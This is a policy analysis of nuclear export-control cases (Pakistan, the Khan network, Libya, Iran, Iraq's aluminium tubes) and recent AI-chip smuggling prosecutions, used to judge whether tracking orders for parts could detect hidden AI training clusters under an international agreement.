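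The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency counted about 300 American demarches by August 1981 and claimed that the tighter controls had delayed Pakistan's enrichment programme by two years. The agency helped to prepare those demarches, so it had an interest in their success, but it gave examples. France had stopped a supply of centrifuge bellows, though only after 1,000 had gone through, and Switzerland had stopped a supply of rotors. The CIA had been less optimistic in December 1978, a month after the British ban, when it warned that Pakistan might still obtain the main parts it lacked. Pakistan soon learned to copy inverters and make its own.

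The ban may have had one lasting effect on Emerson, the supplier. In 1978 the company refused to give up its contract. By 1980, however, it was telling the Department of Energy about a possible new order for Pakistan, according to Nonpro Archive's *Pages 8-9 from FCO 961107 Nuclear Power Matters in Pakistan 1980* (2023). Emerson had lost money on the Weargate contract and was willing to fill the new order, but it knew the sale would look bad if it became public.

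### A steel order in Pennsylvania

In late 1986 Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani-born businessman in Toronto, contacted Carpenter, a steelmaker in Reading, Pennsylvania. He wanted 50,000 pounds (about 23 tonnes) of maraging 350 steel, a very strong grade, and some beryllium, a metal used in nuclear weapons. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Plot to Buy Steel for A-Arms Alleged* (1987), Pervez at first said the steel was for turbines and compressors. Company officials told him those would require far more steel. According to a customs agent's sworn account, one official suggested that the steel was really for a centrifuge plant, and Pervez nodded.

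This order was suspicious because it was too small for the stated use. The manufacturer knew how much maraging steel a turbine builder buys, but a licensing officer might not have.

Carpenter alerted the US Customs Service. One agent posed as a company representative and another as an official who could issue an export licence, and Pervez paid the second agent a $1,000 bribe. Carpenter produced this grade only to special order and never made the batch. Customs arrested Pervez in July 1987. Because the first enquiry had served as a warning, the eight months before the arrest did no harm, and the agents used them to collect evidence.

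Carpenter's suspicion was unusually important under the law. International controls named maraging steel tubes, but the raw bars that Pervez wanted needed a licence only if the exporter had reason to know that they were for enrichment. A less curious supplier might have had no such reason. The Dual-Use List removed that condition five years later.

Pervez was buying for Multinational Inc., a Pakistani firm that State Department cables from 1985 had linked to Khan, according to the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013). The cables concerned an earlier case involving aluminium tubes in West Germany. Prosecutors also showed the jury Pervez's notebooks, which contained the line "my expert is procurement manager for nuclear plant".

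At a meeting in August 1987, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, Pakistan's ruler, protested that the steel had 20 or more uses. Michael Armacost, a senior State Department official, told him that the only apparent use for this grade was in a gas centrifuge. Both men already knew about the hidden programme before this case. Armacost said at the meeting that Pakistan's plant at Kahuta had already enriched uranium above 90 per cent. The Pervez case exposed a buyer and his contacts and stopped one consignment.

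In December 1987 the jury convicted Pervez of conspiracy, of attempting to export beryllium and of making false statements about the steel. Inam Ul-Haq, the head of Multinational, had left the United States before agents could arrest him. US law required the government to end aid to any country whose agents illegally sought such goods in America to make nuclear explosives. In January 1988 President Reagan found that the law applied, then waived the penalty because American aid to fighters in Afghanistan went through Pakistan. Pervez later won a new trial and went free in 1990 after pleading to the beryllium charge alone.

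### Ten thousand centrifuges for Libya

Khan's purchasing organisation began by equipping Pakistan, but in the late 1980s he and his suppliers also started selling centrifuge technology abroad, first to Iran and then to Libya. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab* (2008) traces the Libyan deals. Khan offered Libya the technology in January 1984, but Libya declined because the project seemed too demanding. It received some drawings and components in 1991. In 1997 it received 20 assembled L-1 centrifuges, a simpler type, and parts for 200 more. Two of the more advanced L-2 centrifuges arrived in September 2000. Libya then ordered 5,000 L-2s, and later 10,000, along with the vacuum equipment, piping and drive systems for them.

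Anyone who saw that whole order would have recognised an enrichment plant, but the network made sure that few people saw all of it by acting as an intermediary and sharing out the manufacturing. The IAEA listed 13 countries where the network had dealt with companies or individuals, including Germany, Japan, Malaysia, Spain, Switzerland and Turkey.

A precision engineering company in Malaysia machined centrifuge parts for a customer in Dubai. Malaysian police reported in February 2004 that one of Khan's associates, B.S.A. Tahir, had arranged the contract and that the company had not known what the parts were for. Workshops in Turkey imported components, largely from Europe, assembled them into centrifuge motors and frequency converters, and sent these on through Dubai.

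Because the work was divided this way, most suppliers received orders that looked like ordinary business. A European firm that sold electronic components to a Turkish electronics workshop had a customer with an obvious use for them, and the converters were finished only outside the countries with the strictest controls. The Dual-Use List was in force by then, but it was weak on component parts.

L-2 parts began to arrive in Libya in large quantities in December 2002. In October 2003 the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship, was carrying more of them from Dubai. American and British intelligence services knew what was on board. The owner diverted the ship to Taranto, Italy, at the German government's request, and officials there removed five containers of centrifuge parts.

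The intelligence came at least partly from people inside the network. George Tenet, then the director of the CIA, said in February 2004 that American spies had penetrated it over several years. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who had worked at the Malaysian factory, told Swiss television in 2009 that he had tipped off the Americans about the shipment. The authorities who seized the cargo missed another container of L-2 parts, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2004). The container reached Libya in March 2004, and Libya itself told the IAEA about it.

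Libya announced on 19 December 2003 that it was giving up its weapons programmes. The seizure may have hastened that decision but doesn't explain it alone, because Libya had been negotiating secretly with Britain and the United States since March. Inspectors found the L-2 parts still in their boxes. Libya had received none of the rotating parts and had never enriched uranium.

The seizure of the *BBC China* came six years after the first deliveries of complete L-1 machines and about three years after the L-2 order. Some of that delay was probably deliberate. If the CIA had been inside the network for years, as Tenet said, it could have acted sooner but would then have learned less about the other members.

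### Orders, suppliers and informants

Of these cases, the British one is the best evidence that parts orders can reveal a programme. According to the National Security Archive, British customs officials detected a pattern of suspicious purchases that led to the discovery of Pakistan's enrichment effort in 1978. American analysts had been concentrating on plutonium until the orders drew their attention to enrichment as another route to the bomb.

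The British recognised what the orders could mean partly because Britain ran its own centrifuge enrichment plant as a member of Urenco, so its officials knew what a high-frequency inverter might be for. The timing also helped. Officials with the same expertise had looked at a similar approach in 1975 and not pursued it, but in the summer of 1978 France was cancelling its sale of the reprocessing plant, and Western governments were already asking what Pakistan would do next.

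The orders also could not show where the plant was. The Americans had satellite photographs for that, and in January 1979 their ambassador apparently confronted General Zia with pictures of Kahuta. The parts trade gave them a reason to look for the building, but other intelligence services had to find it.

The Pervez warning is harder to classify. It came from the trade, since nobody had planted an informant at Carpenter, but it also depended on human judgment. A clerk with a complete file of the world's maraging steel orders would have seen only a modest purchase by a Toronto trader. Carpenter's officials knew their customers' habits, asked a follow-up question and were willing to lose a sale worth a quarter of a million dollars. Emerson had a larger contract and, before November 1978, no legal reason to refuse it.

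Before the seizure, most of the information about Libya seems to have come from human sources. Trade records mattered more afterwards, when the IAEA used payment and shipping documents to check what Libya told it, but those records had gaps. Libya's first account of its nuclear history left out its dealings with Khan before 1995. The agency learned of them from members of the network only in early 2007, more than three years after Libya had opened its sites to inspectors.

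A scheme for network gear that relied on sales records alone would therefore lack much of what made the nuclear warnings usable. It would also need people at the manufacturers who recognise odd orders and have a reason to report them, and probably informants to detect buyers as careful as Khan's.

### What the programmes could not do without

These episodes support a narrower version of the premise of necessity. Pakistan needed inverters to run centrifuges, but it did not have to buy them from Emerson. Once it had a few examples and the design information, it could have inverters made elsewhere or build them itself. The British controls put pressure on the programme until Pakistan learned how to do this.

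Khan's buyers also had a substitute for maraging steel. The L-1 had aluminium rotors, and the buyers were looking for aluminium tubes in West Germany a year before Pervez approached Carpenter.

Libya's case fits the premise best. Its programme had large numbers of L-2 parts but could not use them because the rotors had not arrived, and Libya lacked the engineers and factories to make rotors quickly. The same component can therefore be a bottleneck for one buyer and only an inconvenience for another, depending on what each can make at home. For network gear, the countries most likely to build a large hidden cluster are also the most capable, so they would be in Pakistan's position or better.

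### Warnings that came in time and warnings that did not

The delays had different causes. Between 1975 and 1978, British officials had a clue but did not recognise its significance, and when they did become suspicious, they had no law under which to act. After Allaun's question in July 1978, changing the rules took more than three months, and the Tilbury shipment left during that time. Carpenter reported Pervez before making any steel. In the Libyan case, the agencies with the best information may have preferred to wait.

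Pakistan still had a plant to build in 1978, so later refusals could slow it down, and Libya was years away from enriching uranium when the *BBC China* reached Taranto. For an AI training run, a three-year lapse would be too long, and so would the time Britain took to amend its export order in 1978. Of the three cases, only the Pervez case had a fast enough response, and it depended on a supplier who was suspicious from the first conversation.

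People who regard the nuclear record as a success can point out that purchases exposed Pakistan's enrichment programme years before it had a bomb, against the expectations of American analysts. The refusals that followed raised the programme's costs and, if the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was right, gave other governments two more years. Sceptics can reply that Pakistan still enriched uranium to weapons grade and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's organisation kept buying after the 1978 ban, the Pervez trial and the Dual-Use List's entry into force, and it found new customers.

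Pakistan's success is weaker evidence against tracking than it looks, because the precedent is meant to show only that orders for parts can reveal a hidden programme. Governments knew about Kahuta for most of the time that Pakistan was enriching uranium there. They failed to stop it because other suppliers were available, Pakistan learned to make parts itself, and the US government eventually cared more about Afghanistan. Governments that joined an AI agreement would face the same kind of political choice after detecting a hidden programme, however good their records were.

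A more serious problem is that the success story rests on cases that came to light. Iraq's dual-use purchases, which prompted the Dual-Use List, had not exposed its programme before the Gulf War. Pakistan's inverter purchases therefore show that orders for parts can reveal a hidden programme, but not that they usually do.

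## How buyers evade controls or make parts themselves: Iran and smuggled AI chips

Pakistan's order for Emerson inverters alerted British officials because it went to a factory in Britain. The premise of outside supply is that other builders will also have to buy from firms whose sales come to the attention of governments monitoring the trade. Buyers who know about the controls try to avoid notice. They can disguise the customer, send the goods through a third country, choose a product just below the control threshold, or make the part at home.

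Iran has disguised the customer, shipped goods through other countries, bought parts below the control threshold, and made parts itself. The first two methods leave a record of the sale, but with a false name or destination. A purchase below the threshold may need no licence, in which case the licensing office never learns of it. Domestic production leaves, at most, records of foreign orders for materials and machines.

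### Iran's purchases from the Khan network

Iran got its centrifuge designs and first machines from Pakistan, according to *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters* (Albright and Stricker, 2010). The machines were P1s, and Iran named its own copies the IR-1. Both Pakistan and Iran have acknowledged that the Khan network supplied 500 P1s, according to *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010). The network was itself evading export controls, so no licensing office had an Iranian customer to question.

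Iran assembled and tested the centrifuges between 1997 and 2002 at a Tehran workshop called Kalaye Electric. The name means "electric goods", and the Institute for Science and International Security's *ISIS Imagery Brief* (2005) suggests that Iran chose it as a disguise. Iran kept its sites secret for longer than the programme itself. A chapter by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, in *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014, edited by Sokolski) cites newspaper reports suggesting that foreign governments had detected Iran's centrifuge work before January 1991. The large plant at Natanz became public only in 2002, when an Iranian opposition group named it.

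Once Iran wanted to build centrifuges in large numbers, its buyers had to approach ordinary suppliers. In 2004 the IAEA reported that a contractor working for the Iranian government had tried to buy 4,000 magnets for the P2, a more advanced centrifuge, and had hinted at much larger orders. A Western diplomat told the Los Angeles Times (2004) that each machine takes two magnets, so this looked like more than a small research project. The contractor presumably mentioned future orders to interest the supplier, but doing so also revealed the scale of the plan.

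### The MKS pressure transducers

A pressure transducer turns the pressure of a gas into an electrical signal. Chipmakers use accurate ones to monitor their vacuum chambers, and an enrichment plant can use them to monitor the gas in its centrifuges. MKS Instruments, a Massachusetts company, needed a licence to export its transducers to China and could not legally export them to Iran at all.

Sihai Cheng, a Chinese trader, had been selling Chinese-made parts with nuclear uses to an Iranian associate since 2005. He had sold thousands of them, according to *Chinese national detained in United Kingdom for illegally exporting US manufactured parts*, an announcement by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. In 2009 the two men turned to American pressure transducers. Over the next two years, Cheng ordered more than 1,000, worth over $1.8 million, through employees at MKS's Shanghai office, according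 to the Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Man Convicted on Charges of Exporting U.S.-Origin Pressure Transducers to Iran*. He told the employees he represented a Hong Kong trading company.

The conspirators obtained US export licences for these sales by fraud, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, in *Extradited Chinese National Guilty of Supplying Iran with Goods*. When the transducers reached Shanghai, Cheng inspected them and removed their serial numbers. On his associate's instructions, he sent them to Tehran in small batches so that the manufacturer would not notice.

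British police detained Cheng, and Britain extradited him to the United States in December 2014. He pleaded guilty a year later, and in January 2016 a Boston judge sentenced him to nine years in prison. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts put the total at 1,185 transducers and said Cheng knew they were going to Kalaye Electric (*Extradited Chinese National Sentenced to Nine Years for Providing U.S. Goods*). MKS cooperated with the investigation and was not a target.

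In this case the part came from an American firm, and the American government had records of sales, but they named the wrong customer. An analyst adding up licences would have seen a Chinese trading firm buying transducers at under $2,000 each, in a country with many chip factories. Only a check at the stated customer's site was likely to reveal that the transducers were missing. Some of them also appeared in a published photograph of Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, then Iran's president, standing beside centrifuges at Natanz fitted with MKS transducers.

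### Front companies and the UN panel

The United Nations had put Kalaye Electric on its sanctions list in December 2006, more than two years before Cheng's first shipment. But blacklisting a company does little if others can buy for it. The Wisconsin Project's Iran Watch website lists 13 companies and groups that have bought for Kalaye, and a supplier checking its customer against the UN list would have had to recognise all of them too.

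Buyers of military goods used similar methods. *Iranian Entities' Illicit Military Procurement Networks* (Albright, Brannan and Scheel, 2009) describes a 2008 US indictment that accused 16 people and companies of obtaining goods for Iran through Dubai and Malaysia by making false statements about who would use them. Buyers who route goods through a third country usually also disguise the end user, because they need a believable customer there.

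In 2010 the UN Security Council created a Panel of Experts to monitor its sanctions on Iran. The panel's reports from 2011 to 2015 describe front companies, false paperwork, goods passing through third countries, and one shipment of titanium tubes hidden inside steel pipes. In 2014 the panel noted that governments were reporting fewer attempted purchases. This could have meant that Iran was buying less, perhaps because of the nuclear negotiations, or that its buyers had become harder to catch.

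In April 2015 Britain told the panel that it knew of an active Iranian nuclear procurement network linked to Kalaye Electric and to TESA, Iran's main centrifuge manufacturer. By then Kalaye had been on the UN list for more than eight years. Earlier that year Czech officials had stopped a sale of compressors to Iran after false documents made them suspicious. The panel closed in January 2016 under the nuclear deal, which gave Iran an approved channel for such purchases.

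### Buying below the threshold

The UN panel also found that Iran sought goods that performed just below the thresholds on international control lists. These thresholds can be high. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's entry for large vacuum pumps starts at 15,000 litres a second, so a smaller pump can be very capable and still not need a licence.

The European Union closed much of this gap, but only for Iran. One annex of its 2012 sanctions regulation, reproduced in Respectus' *Regulation 267/2012* (2023), repeats the ordinary nuclear lists. Another adds goods that fall below those lists' limits. It covers turbomolecular pumps, which push gas out with fast-turning blades, starting at 400 litres a second, while the international threshold is more than 37 times as high. It also covers several other kinds of pump, whatever their speed, and maraging steel of any strength.

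For frequency converters, the EU instead lowered the minimum power from 40 volt-amperes to 10 watts but left the frequency threshold at 600 hertz. The annex also exempts converters whose built-in communication protocols tie them to a particular kind of industrial machine, if they can't be used for anything else at the listed performance.

The lower pump threshold affected a lot of innocent trade. Albright and Stricker point out that turbomolecular pumps are common in high-technology industry and not typical of centrifuge plants. An order for one would therefore have been weak evidence of enrichment. The EU could accept the effect on trade because the rule covered only one country, which was already suspect, and European laboratories could still buy the pumps freely. The rule also depended on knowing a pump's destination, so a trader in another country who hid the Iranian customer would have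 faced only the ordinary threshold.

Governments could likewise apply a low threshold for network gear to one country if they already suspected it of building a hidden cluster. Without a specific suspect, they would have to apply it to every country, and the list would then cover a large part of the world's ordinary data-centre trade.

### What Stuxnet suggests about Iran's converters

Some of the best public evidence about Iran's frequency converters comes from Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010. It took over industrial control equipment and changed the speed of motors. Many analysts believe the United States and Israel built it to damage centrifuges at Natanz.

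Symantec, an American security company, found that Stuxnet acted only if the equipment included frequency converters from at least one of two makers, Vacon in Finland or Fararo Paya in Tehran. The converters also had to be running between 807 and 1,210 hertz, well above the 600-hertz threshold.

Albright and colleagues could find no confirmation that Natanz had either make of converter, though there are reasons to suspect it used both. The attackers presumably had some reason to choose those two makes, and Albright and colleagues found that one frequency in the code matched the normal running frequency of the IR-1. Iran had also replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than the usual breakages would explain, but they acknowledged that faulty manufacturing might have caused the failures.

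The IAEA could not settle the question. Its inspectors visited Natanz regularly, and Iran had declared much of the plant's centrifuge equipment, but not the type or origin of its converters. If Stuxnet was aimed at Natanz, its creators knew more about the plant's power supplies than the inspectors did. The creators may have learned this from trade records, informants or hacked computers.

Converters sold under an Iranian maker's name may still have been largely foreign. Albright and Stricker thought the Iranian company Fararo Paya was unlikely to have built converters for the enrichment plants from scratch. It more probably assembled them from major foreign components, which are less strictly controlled, or imported complete units. Iran also bought converters from German and Turkish companies.

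A buyer that makes its own converters this way orders electronic components that thousands of factories use, instead of a recognisable converter. It still depends on foreign suppliers, but a licensing officer is much less likely to recognise what the parts are for. General-purpose controllers from the German company Siemens, the type that Stuxnet attacked, posed the same problem. Iran obtained some in 2002 or 2003, and the IAEA found that it had probably diverted them to its nuclear programme. Siemens then stopped selling them to Iran.

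More recent US sanctions notices suggest that Iran still combines home production with imports. In April 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned one Iranian company that made aluminium products for TESA and another that helped TESA obtain components from foreign suppliers. Later that year, after the UN's sanctions on Iran came back into force, the Treasury named more purchasing networks in the Gulf, Turkey and China, mostly buying for missiles and drones. These are accusations by a government at odds with Iran, and sanctions notices seldom give the evidence behind them, but they are consistent with what the courts and the UN panel found earlier.

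### Kemp's case against relying on supply controls

Kemp (2014) argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that almost any state could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials. If he is right, the assumption that builders need outside suppliers is wrong for the programmes that matter most, because a determined builder can avoid placing orders that would reveal its programme.

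He argues that the basic centrifuge, which dates from the 1950s and 1960s, has not become harder to make, while machine tools, computers and published information have all improved. In his chapter for Sokolski's book, he counted 20 countries that had succeeded in acquiring centrifuges. Seventeen began with small, simple machines that export controls don't effectively restrict, and 14 developed them without foreign assistance to a level suitable for making weapons. Where the dates are known, countries working alone took about two years on average to get a basic design ready for mass production.

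Kemp thinks export controls are of limited use against such a programme because they work best on specialised goods, and a simple centrifuge needs few of these. Catch-all controls could in principle stop sales of the other goods, but only if an exporter or official already has reason to think that the buyer is working on a weapon. Somebody therefore has to detect the programme first.

The programmes that avoided foreign suppliers were the hardest to detect. The Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957, and the United States learned of it only after the Soviet collapse, some 34 years later. American intelligence judged in 1964 that China had no centrifuge technology, although Chinese engineers were already working on their second generation of centrifuges. By contrast, a disproportionate share of what American intelligence knew about Libya's programme came from the country's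 purchases. Kemp suspected that shutting down the black market could lead future builders to work alone and stay hidden.

Trade surveillance detects programmes that buy parts abroad, so a precedent based on the programmes it detected will exaggerate how much builders depend on foreign parts.

Other writers draw the opposite conclusion from some of the same countries. The presentation *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* says that Pakistan, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges by themselves and relied on illicit and questionable foreign purchases. The Federation of American Scientists' *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* argues that the necessary materials, parts and precision tools are unusual enough that governments can monitor trade in them.

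Iran's timeline fits both accounts. Its programme began in about 1985 and completed its first full cascade, of 164 machines, in March 2006, according to Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*. That took about twenty years, far longer than Kemp's two-year average, although a working cascade is a later stage than a finished design. Kemp's critics think the delay shows how hard centrifuges are to build in a country without an advanced industry. Kemp blames the foreign help, because Khan sold his customers incomplete drawings of a difficult machine. In Kemp's view, they might have done better with a simpler design of their own.

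Kemp's numbers are less decisive than they look. Most of the independent programmes date from the 1960s and 1970s, and several were in countries with strong engineering industries, such as Britain, Germany and Japan. In addition, "without foreign assistance" means only that nobody abroad helped develop the centrifuge. The builders may still have bought foreign steel, instruments or machine tools, which are the purchases a trade monitor would look for.

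In 2009 Iran already had thousands of centrifuges and the factories to make more, yet its buyers were paying a trader in China to smuggle American transducers. Iran might have managed without them, and its buyers may simply have preferred a better instrument. But even with considerable production at home, Iran still left a trail of purchases abroad.

Kemp accepts that controls have had some effect. Early detection of the Iranian and Pakistani programmes let other governments obstruct purchases and delay both programmes, though neither country gave up. He would keep controls on sensitive technology, partly because they slow the spread of higher-performance centrifuges, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). He also told MIT News, in *3 Questions*, that running a research programme remains hard, and that poor organisation seems to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq.

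The evidence best supports a limited version of the premise, that a country is likely to buy abroad if it wants many centrifuges quickly or wants better ones than it can design itself. A patient country with good engineers can accept a basic machine and buy less, and no one knows how many have tried this unnoticed.

### Smuggled AI chips

Buyers in China have responded to the American chip controls of October 2022 much as Iran's buyers did to nuclear controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because trade records reveal little about the smuggling. Court cases give firmer figures, but for far fewer chips.

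In February 2025 prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging they had lied to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The American companies Dell and Supermicro had supplied the servers to firms in Singapore, which sent them to Malaysia. Officials thought the servers might contain restricted Nvidia chips and that Malaysia might not be their final destination. The transactions were worth about $390 million. The investigation began with an anonymous tip.

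In August 2025, US prosecutors charged two people who ran a company in California. Export records showed at least 20 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, but the payments came from firms in Hong Kong and mainland China. A US official in Singapore also could not find one supposed customer at its stated address. Investigators gathered this evidence without having to inspect a chip, by comparing export declarations with bank payments and checking the address in person.

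In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida accused four people of sending 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China through Malaysia in two shipments. Federal agents stopped two more shipments, containing ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100 chips and 50 separate H200s. The alleged front was a Tampa company with "Realtor" in its name. If that company had bought the chips under its own name, a careful supplier would have seen that they didn't fit its stated business as easily as in any nuclear case.

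The owner of a Houston company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to taking part in a larger scheme, which the Justice Department made public that December. Over about eight months, he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s, or roughly 5,000 chips at about $30,000 each. Buyers claimed the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries such as Thailand, and workers at American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. The Houston company received more than $50 million from China.

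The biggest case so far became public in March 2026, when federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to Supermicro, including one of its founders. They did not charge Supermicro. According to the indictment, a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. The accused allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers to satisfy inspectors checking that the real ones were still there.

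The Pervez case depended on a steelmaker that questioned an odd order. In the New York case, people on the selling side allegedly helped to hide one. MKS's Shanghai office is a milder example, since Cheng placed his orders through its employees. A tracking scheme that relies on suppliers to report suspicious customers needs some check on the suppliers too. The dummy servers also suggest that a quick look at the customer's racks will not be enough.

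### Whether network gear travelled with the chips

The charges in these cases concern chips and servers and include no count of switches or optical transceivers. Some network gear was shipped inside the servers, because a server for AI training normally contains network cards and direct links between its own accelerators. The switches and transceivers that connect one server to another are bought separately.

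If a server with eight accelerators costs roughly $300,000, $510 million would buy about 1,700 servers containing 13,600 accelerators. A single cluster of that size would need at least 27,000 transceivers, assuming two per accelerator, the lower figure in the earlier example. The chips may have gone to many smaller sites, but those would need network gear too.

American rules restrict AI chips far more tightly than ordinary network gear, so a buyer in China could get switches and transceivers openly, including from Chinese manufacturers. Prosecutors would have no reason to include these lawful purchases, so the absence of transceivers from the charges doesn't show that the smugglers had trouble finding them. If an AI agreement restricted or tracked network gear, buyers would have a reason to hide those purchases too, and the traders who now deal in smuggled servers could presumably smuggle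 the network gear as well.

### Which of the four responses recur

Disguised buyers and third-country routes recur throughout the chip cases and are, if anything, easier to arrange than in Cheng's time. Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand have large data-centre or electronics industries, so a big order from there is not odd in itself. A false customer for AI servers only has to pass as a data centre, which is easier than passing as a factory that could use centrifuge transducers.

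Buyers of AI chips have also bought below the threshold, though in this case the seller designed a chip to fit under it. After the United States dropped its limit on chip-to-chip links in October 2023, Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market. It had fast links but much less computing power than Nvidia's best chips, the reverse of the A800. The United States required a licence for the H20 from April 2025 and agreed that summer to let sales resume. One well-known company sold these chips openly, so a government could have asked it how many had gone to China, and a reporting requirement would keep below-threshold purchases from going unnoticed.

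Like Iran's frequency converters, the Ascend AI accelerators sold by the Chinese electronics company Huawei were only partly homemade. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took one apart and found a chip made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, which American rules barred from supplying Huawei. By then, TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo, another Chinese company, after noticing that a chip it made for Sophgo matched the one in the Ascend. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

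The real purpose of a large disguised order to the world's leading chip manufacturer therefore became clear only after a physical examination of the finished product. China has since made more of these chips itself, but its factories still import much of their advanced equipment.

Kemp's argument applies only partly to AI. A weapon made with uranium from crude centrifuges is still a nuclear weapon, so a country loses little by accepting a basic machine. A country that accepts weaker accelerators needs more of them for the same training run, and more electricity and network gear to run and connect them. Making chips at home would remove the foreign orders for accelerators but increase demand for switches and transceivers. That extra demand would help a tracker only if the country had to buy those parts abroad.

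## How much a suspicious order proves

A government that tracks orders can miss a hidden programme if the buyer invents a customer or makes parts at home. It can also raise a false alarm over an order that looks like part of a hidden programme but has some other purpose. It therefore needs to know how likely a programme is after an alarm and after a long silence. An alarm is weak evidence of a programme if ordinary orders often set it off. A long silence does little to rule one out if hidden programmes often go undetected.

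### Iraq's aluminium tubes

The best-documented false alarm of this kind began in 2000, when Iraq's military procurement organisation asked a Baghdad trader for 60,000 aluminium tubes. *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (Albright 2003), which draws partly on interviews with the dealers, traces the order through a Jordanian trading company and an Australian one to a factory in southern China. Each tube was to be 900 millimetres long and 81 millimetres across, with a wall 3.3 millimetres thick, and made of 7075-T6, a very strong alloy. When the Australian supplier asked what the tubes were for, he received a letter saying that a Canadian firm would turn them into car parts. Jordan seized the first shipment, about 2,000 tubes, in 2001.

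The order had nearly every warning sign found in the Pakistani and Iranian cases. The 2023 version of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's Dual-Use List covers high-strength aluminium tubes more than 75 millimetres across. The buyer wanted tens of thousands of them, used middlemen and lied about what the tubes were for. Iraq had also hidden an enrichment programme a decade earlier.

The CIA concluded that Iraq meant to make the tubes into centrifuge rotors. It pointed out that they resembled rotors in designs from the 1940s and 1950s, and argued that Iraq was demanding more precision, at a higher price, than a rocket needed. The US Army's specialists on conventional weapons agreed that the tubes would make poor rocket bodies. In October 2002 most US intelligence agencies accepted the CIA's view in a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for policymakers that called the tubes "compelling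 evidence" of a revived nuclear programme. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the WMD Commission's 2005 report, reconstructs this debate. Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman led the presidential commission.

The Energy Department, which had most of the government's centrifuge expertise, disagreed. Its specialists accepted that Iraq could turn the tubes into rotors but thought the tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick for the job. A centrifuge with these rotors would have had only a quarter to a fifth of the capacity of a prototype Iraq had built before 1991. Iraq would also have had to cut each tube to less than half its length and, by the CIA's own revised calculation, shave the wall down to one millimetre. A buyer planning such changes had little reason to insist on precise dimensions.

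A rocket needed no such changes. The tubes had the same alloy, diameter and wall thickness as those in the Nasser 81, an artillery rocket Iraq had copied from an Italian model. After the 1991 war, Iraq had declared 160,000 tubes of exactly this description to inspectors. By 1998 only about 50,000 were left, so Iraq had a plausible reason to buy more.

The size of the order also fitted rockets better than centrifuges. The Energy Department estimated that Iraq was seeking enough tubes, over several attempts, for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, more than any country with a secret weapons programme had ever run.

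The other CIA arguments were weak too. The estimate treated a price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign of high priority, but an American manufacturer had quoted the Energy Department $19.27. Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* summarises a reply to the precision argument from engineers outside the agency, who said that a rocket team without much confidence in its skills would copy a foreign design as exactly as it could. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket, but the agency declined because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

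International inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and made 139 nuclear inspections in their first two months, focusing mainly on the tubes, according to UN News (2003). In February 2003 the IAEA reported that Iraq really had been making such rockets, but it was still asking why the specifications were so tight. Iraq then handed over design papers, purchase records and committee minutes.

These gave a rather ordinary explanation, which the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* set out on 7 March. Engineers had taken the original tolerances (the permitted variation in each dimension) from a few imported rockets before 1987, and a series of committees had changed them as the project stalled and restarted. The agency concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them that way. It promised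 to keep investigating, but the invasion began less than two weeks later.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons, found no evidence of a centrifuge programme after 1991 and judged rockets the best explanation for the tubes. The strict tolerances in the new orders were harder to explain, because the rocket programme had previously used less precise tubes and, just before the war, was accepting lower-quality ones made in Iraq. The group blamed bureaucratic muddle and engineers who tightened specifications to look busy or to protect themselves from an intimidating boss. It reached this explanation, which may be right, only after searching the country and interviewing the people involved.

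The agencies could have avoided the alarm with what they already knew. The Senate intelligence committee concluded in 2004 that the information available before the war indicated that the tubes were for rockets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. The WMD Commission agreed. Albright had a stake in the argument because he had publicly challenged the CIA's case before the war, but both inquiries had access to classified evidence and reached the same conclusion about the tubes.

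### Why a secret order had another purpose

A control list describes what an item can do, and a strong tube of this size can hold either a rocket motor or uranium gas. The American Hydra 70 rocket uses the same alloy, but its tubes are 70 millimetres across, below the nuclear list's limit. Iraq's tubes exceeded the limit because Iraq had copied a slightly wider rocket.

The secrecy doesn't show which use the buyers intended, because they had the same reason to lie whether the tubes were for rockets or centrifuges. United Nations sanctions prohibited Iraq from importing tubes this strong unless they came through the UN, served a permitted purpose and stayed under inspection, so a secret purchase for rockets was illegal too.

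The strength of a sign depends on how many times more often it appears with a hidden programme than without one, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. If a hidden programme would produce a sign 80 per cent of the time and an innocent buyer 5 per cent of the time, the ratio is 16. In sanctioned Iraq, the ratio for secrecy was close to one, so the false paperwork revealed a breach of sanctions but almost nothing about enrichment.

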